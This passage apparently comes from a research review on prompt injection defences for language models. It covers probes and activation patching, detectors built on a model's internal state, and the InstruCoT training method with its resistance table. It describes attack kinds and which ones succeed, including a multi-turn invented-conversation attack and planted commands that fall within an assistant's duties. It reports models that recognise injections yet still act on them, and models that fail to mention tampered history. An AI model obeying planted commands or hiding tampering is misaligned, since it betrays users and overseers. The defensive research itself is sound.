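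The researchers then took runs in which the model obeyed an attack and replaced the vector at the last position with its average from runs in which the model resisted. This had little effect in the first 18 of the 36 layers, but in layer 24 it made the model resist about nine times out of ten. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

The separation may be less clean than it looks. Probes in early layers could be picking up the wording of the attacks, and they did get worse when the researchers disguised the spelling. Replacing only the last vector might also do little in early layers because later layers bring in more information from the rest of the text. Most of the attacks were in the user's message. For commands hidden in retrieved documents, replacing the vector worked no better than random noise of the same size.

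Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two models. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a probe trained to detect the presence of an injection scored 0.90 for attacks that failed but only 0.64 for attacks that succeeded, where 0.5 is guessing. A measure of how far attention moved away from the user's instruction showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. The same contrast appeared in a Gemma model.

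Signs that an injection is present therefore differ from signs that it is steering the answer. Successful and failed attacks may also be worded differently, which could explain some of the gap.

Recognising the risk from an injection isn't enough to protect a model. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that didn't defend against it.

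A model may also fail to report something it can recognize in its input. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations whose earlier messages had been altered. Some models could detect the tampering when asked, but every model mentioned it less than 1% of the time when continuing the conversation.

### InstruCoT

If recognizing an embedded command is separate from obeying it, a developer could train a model to identify such commands before deciding what to do about them. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called InstruCoT. The model lists every instruction in its input, judges whether and why each one conflicts with the developer's instructions, states which ones it should follow, and then answers.

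The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 75,000 examples, including harmless ones to discourage needless refusals. They also trained versions without the written reasoning. The table shows how often the models resisted, averaged over the four models and all attacks of each kind.

| Kind of attack | No defence | Training without reasoning | InstruCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
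| Planted command in the user's message | 10.3% | 53.5% | 91.5% |
| Planted command in outside data | 12.4% | 60.1% | 93.4% |
| Attempt to extract the developer's prompt | 50.8% | 82.3% | 98.0% |
| Harmful request | 56.4% | 83.5% | 90.9% |

Reasoning made the biggest difference when a command blended into the surrounding text. One attack leads up to its command with several rounds of invented conversation on a related topic. When this attack appeared in outside data, the models trained without reasoning resisted it 15.1% of the time and the InstruCoT models 87.7%. This is good evidence that examining a command closely can make a model less likely to obey it. But the tests didn't include the automated search attacks that still defeated StruQ more than half the time.

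The effect on ordinary tasks is less certain. The InstruCoT models scored an average of 82.9% on AlpacaEval, at least as well as models with the other defences. But StruQ and SecAlign also did well on AlpacaEval, and SecAlign still ignored about a quarter of the planted text in Hermon and colleagues' benchmark. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, so it rarely tests whether a model can translate, edit or count text that happens to contain a command. A model can score well on one test and still have a fault that the test doesn't measure. The *Chain-of-Trigger* agent, for example, coped well with blank pages but had a backdoor.

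InstruCoT also makes every answer slower, because the model writes its analysis even when the input is harmless. Chang and colleagues suggest running the analysis only when a small classifier finds something suspicious, but the model would then not analyze commands the classifier missed.

InstruCoT trains a model to reject instructions that conflict with the developer's and to act on those consistent with them. An attacker might exploit this by planting a command that falls within the assistant's normal duties, such as asking an email assistant to forward a thread. However, the training data includes commands that are on topic but just outside the assistant's role, which should help with some of these cases.

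When an input contains both a real task and a planted command, InstruCoT trains the model to mention the command only in its reasoning. The target answer is the same as it would be without the command, so if an application hides the reasoning, the user wouldn't know about the attack. Adding a sentence about the command to the target answers would train the model to report it, and adding examples with harmless commands that need no comment could keep the model from warning about every command.
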